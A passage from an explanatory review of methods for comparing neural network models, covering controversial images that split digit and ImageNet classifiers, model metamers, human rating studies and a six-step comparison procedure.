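where p_A(a | x) is the probability that model A gives to class a, and p_B(b | x) is the probability that model B gives to a different class b. If A gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and B gives "3" a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8. If both give "7" a probability of 0.9, B can give "3" at most 0.1, so the score is at most 0.1. The search starts from white noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score.

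Golan and colleagues applied this method to every pair among nine digit classifiers. For pairs of ordinary classifiers, many of the resulting images looked meaningless to people, although one network confidently output "7" and the other "3". This happened even with a network that had also trained on images without digits.

Thirty people then rated which digits appeared in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. Overall, a generative model predicted the ratings best. This kind of model learns what images of each digit look like instead of only how to tell digits apart. On the ordinary digits alone, standard classifiers predicted the ratings better, so the choice of probes changed which model seemed most like a person.

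One controversial image proves that two models differ, but it doesn't show how often they differ in use. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that the models agree, because the search can get stuck. A disagreement on an image that resembles static may never matter in practice.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues addressed this last problem in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) by searching only among the outputs of an image generator trained on ImageNet. They compared four ImageNet classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to small, deliberate changes to an image. For each of the six pairs of classifiers and each of 56 ordered pairs of classes, they found three images on which the two classifiers disagreed, 1,008 in all. The search used only the classifiers' output probabilities, so it would also work on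 a commercial model that reports them.

Sixty people then chose between the two classes for these images. Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images that targeted it. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers matches the person on every image, so only the differences between classifiers are informative. No classifier did clearly better than the others, although the majority choice of other people predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time.

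The classifiers did better on images that targeted other pairs, matching people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Images that separate models A and B can therefore fail to reveal model C's faults, so a comparison that includes C needs images that target C.

Controversial inputs can also separate representations. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, compared six networks with the same architecture but different training. On random synthetic faces viewed from the front, no network predicted people's similarity judgments significantly better than any other. On faces optimised for disagreement, two of the networks did significantly worse than the other four. Similarities between the networks' representations also fell into distinct groups on these faces, whereas they had overlapped on the random ones.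 Optimisation was not always necessary to separate the networks, since one outperformed the other five on random photorealistic faces.

### Inputs that one model treats as identical

A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer of a network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, create metamers by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the activations match. Later layers then match too, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. The researchers accept a metamer only if it gets the same label and its activations match the photograph's far better than two random training images' activations match each other.

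Metamers show which differences between inputs a model ignores. Suppose model A uses only the first of two input values. Then (3, 5) and (3, 80) are metamers for A. If model B's output is the same for both, B may ignore the second value too. If its output changes, B depends on the second value, which A ignores.

A researcher has to run this test in both directions, because a trivial model can pass in one of them. A model with a constant output gives the same answer on all of A's metamers, so it passes. It fails when it supplies the metamers, because every input is a metamer for it and A's answers on those inputs vary. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that copies its input unchanged has no metamers except the original image, so it always passes when it supplies the metamers.

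Feather and colleagues showed people metamers from ten standard image networks and asked them to assign each one to one of 16 categories. Accuracy was close to chance for metamers from the last layers, and many of these metamers looked like noise. Other networks also generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Much of what a network is insensitive to is therefore specific to that network, even when it classifies photographs much as others do. People and other networks recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more easily.

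Metamers, like the distillation images that Yavuz and colleagues optimised, may look random but contain a great deal of information about the network that produced them. Results from metamers therefore don't apply to independent random pixels. They also don't show how often two models disagree on the task, because the search does not sample a model's metamers evenly.

### A procedure for comparing two models

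1. Before running any probes, name the task and the highest acceptable rate of disagreement, including the rate for any subgroup where errors would be costly. Then measure output agreement on fresh task inputs, with separate samples for those subgroups. A few hundred inputs are often enough, so even an investigator without the training data may be able to collect them.

2. Report the probe distribution in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. "Random noise" is too vague, since the accuracy of Roberts and colleagues' digit students ranged from 12% to 98% depending on the type of noise. The report should give the distribution of pixel values or tokens, any rescaling, the number of probes and the rule for selecting them.

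3. Run the same comparison on pairs of models whose relationship is known. Useful pairs include two training runs of one model, two models trained for unrelated tasks, and two untrained networks. If unrelated models score almost as high as the pair under study, the score shows little. This can easily happen with CKA, whose chance level can exceed 0.9 on noise.

4. Check that the method can identify a known model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, simulated human similarity judgments from each of 20 vision models, then refitted all 20 to the simulated data. Even with millions of judgments, the model that had produced the data came out best less than 80% of the time. The refitting made different models too similar, so a comparison that allows such adjustments needs this check most.

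5. Repeat the measurement on several distributions and report each result separately, because an average can hide a large disagreement on one of them. A second natural dataset tests whether the result holds beyond the first. Matched inputs can help explain a difference, and controversial inputs can find rare ones.

6. Use noise only for questions it can answer. A repeatable disagreement on noise proves that two models are not the same function, once the researcher has ruled out randomness in their outputs. Agreement on noise can also help trace a shared origin, but it is evidence of copying only if independently trained models for the same task agree clearly less.
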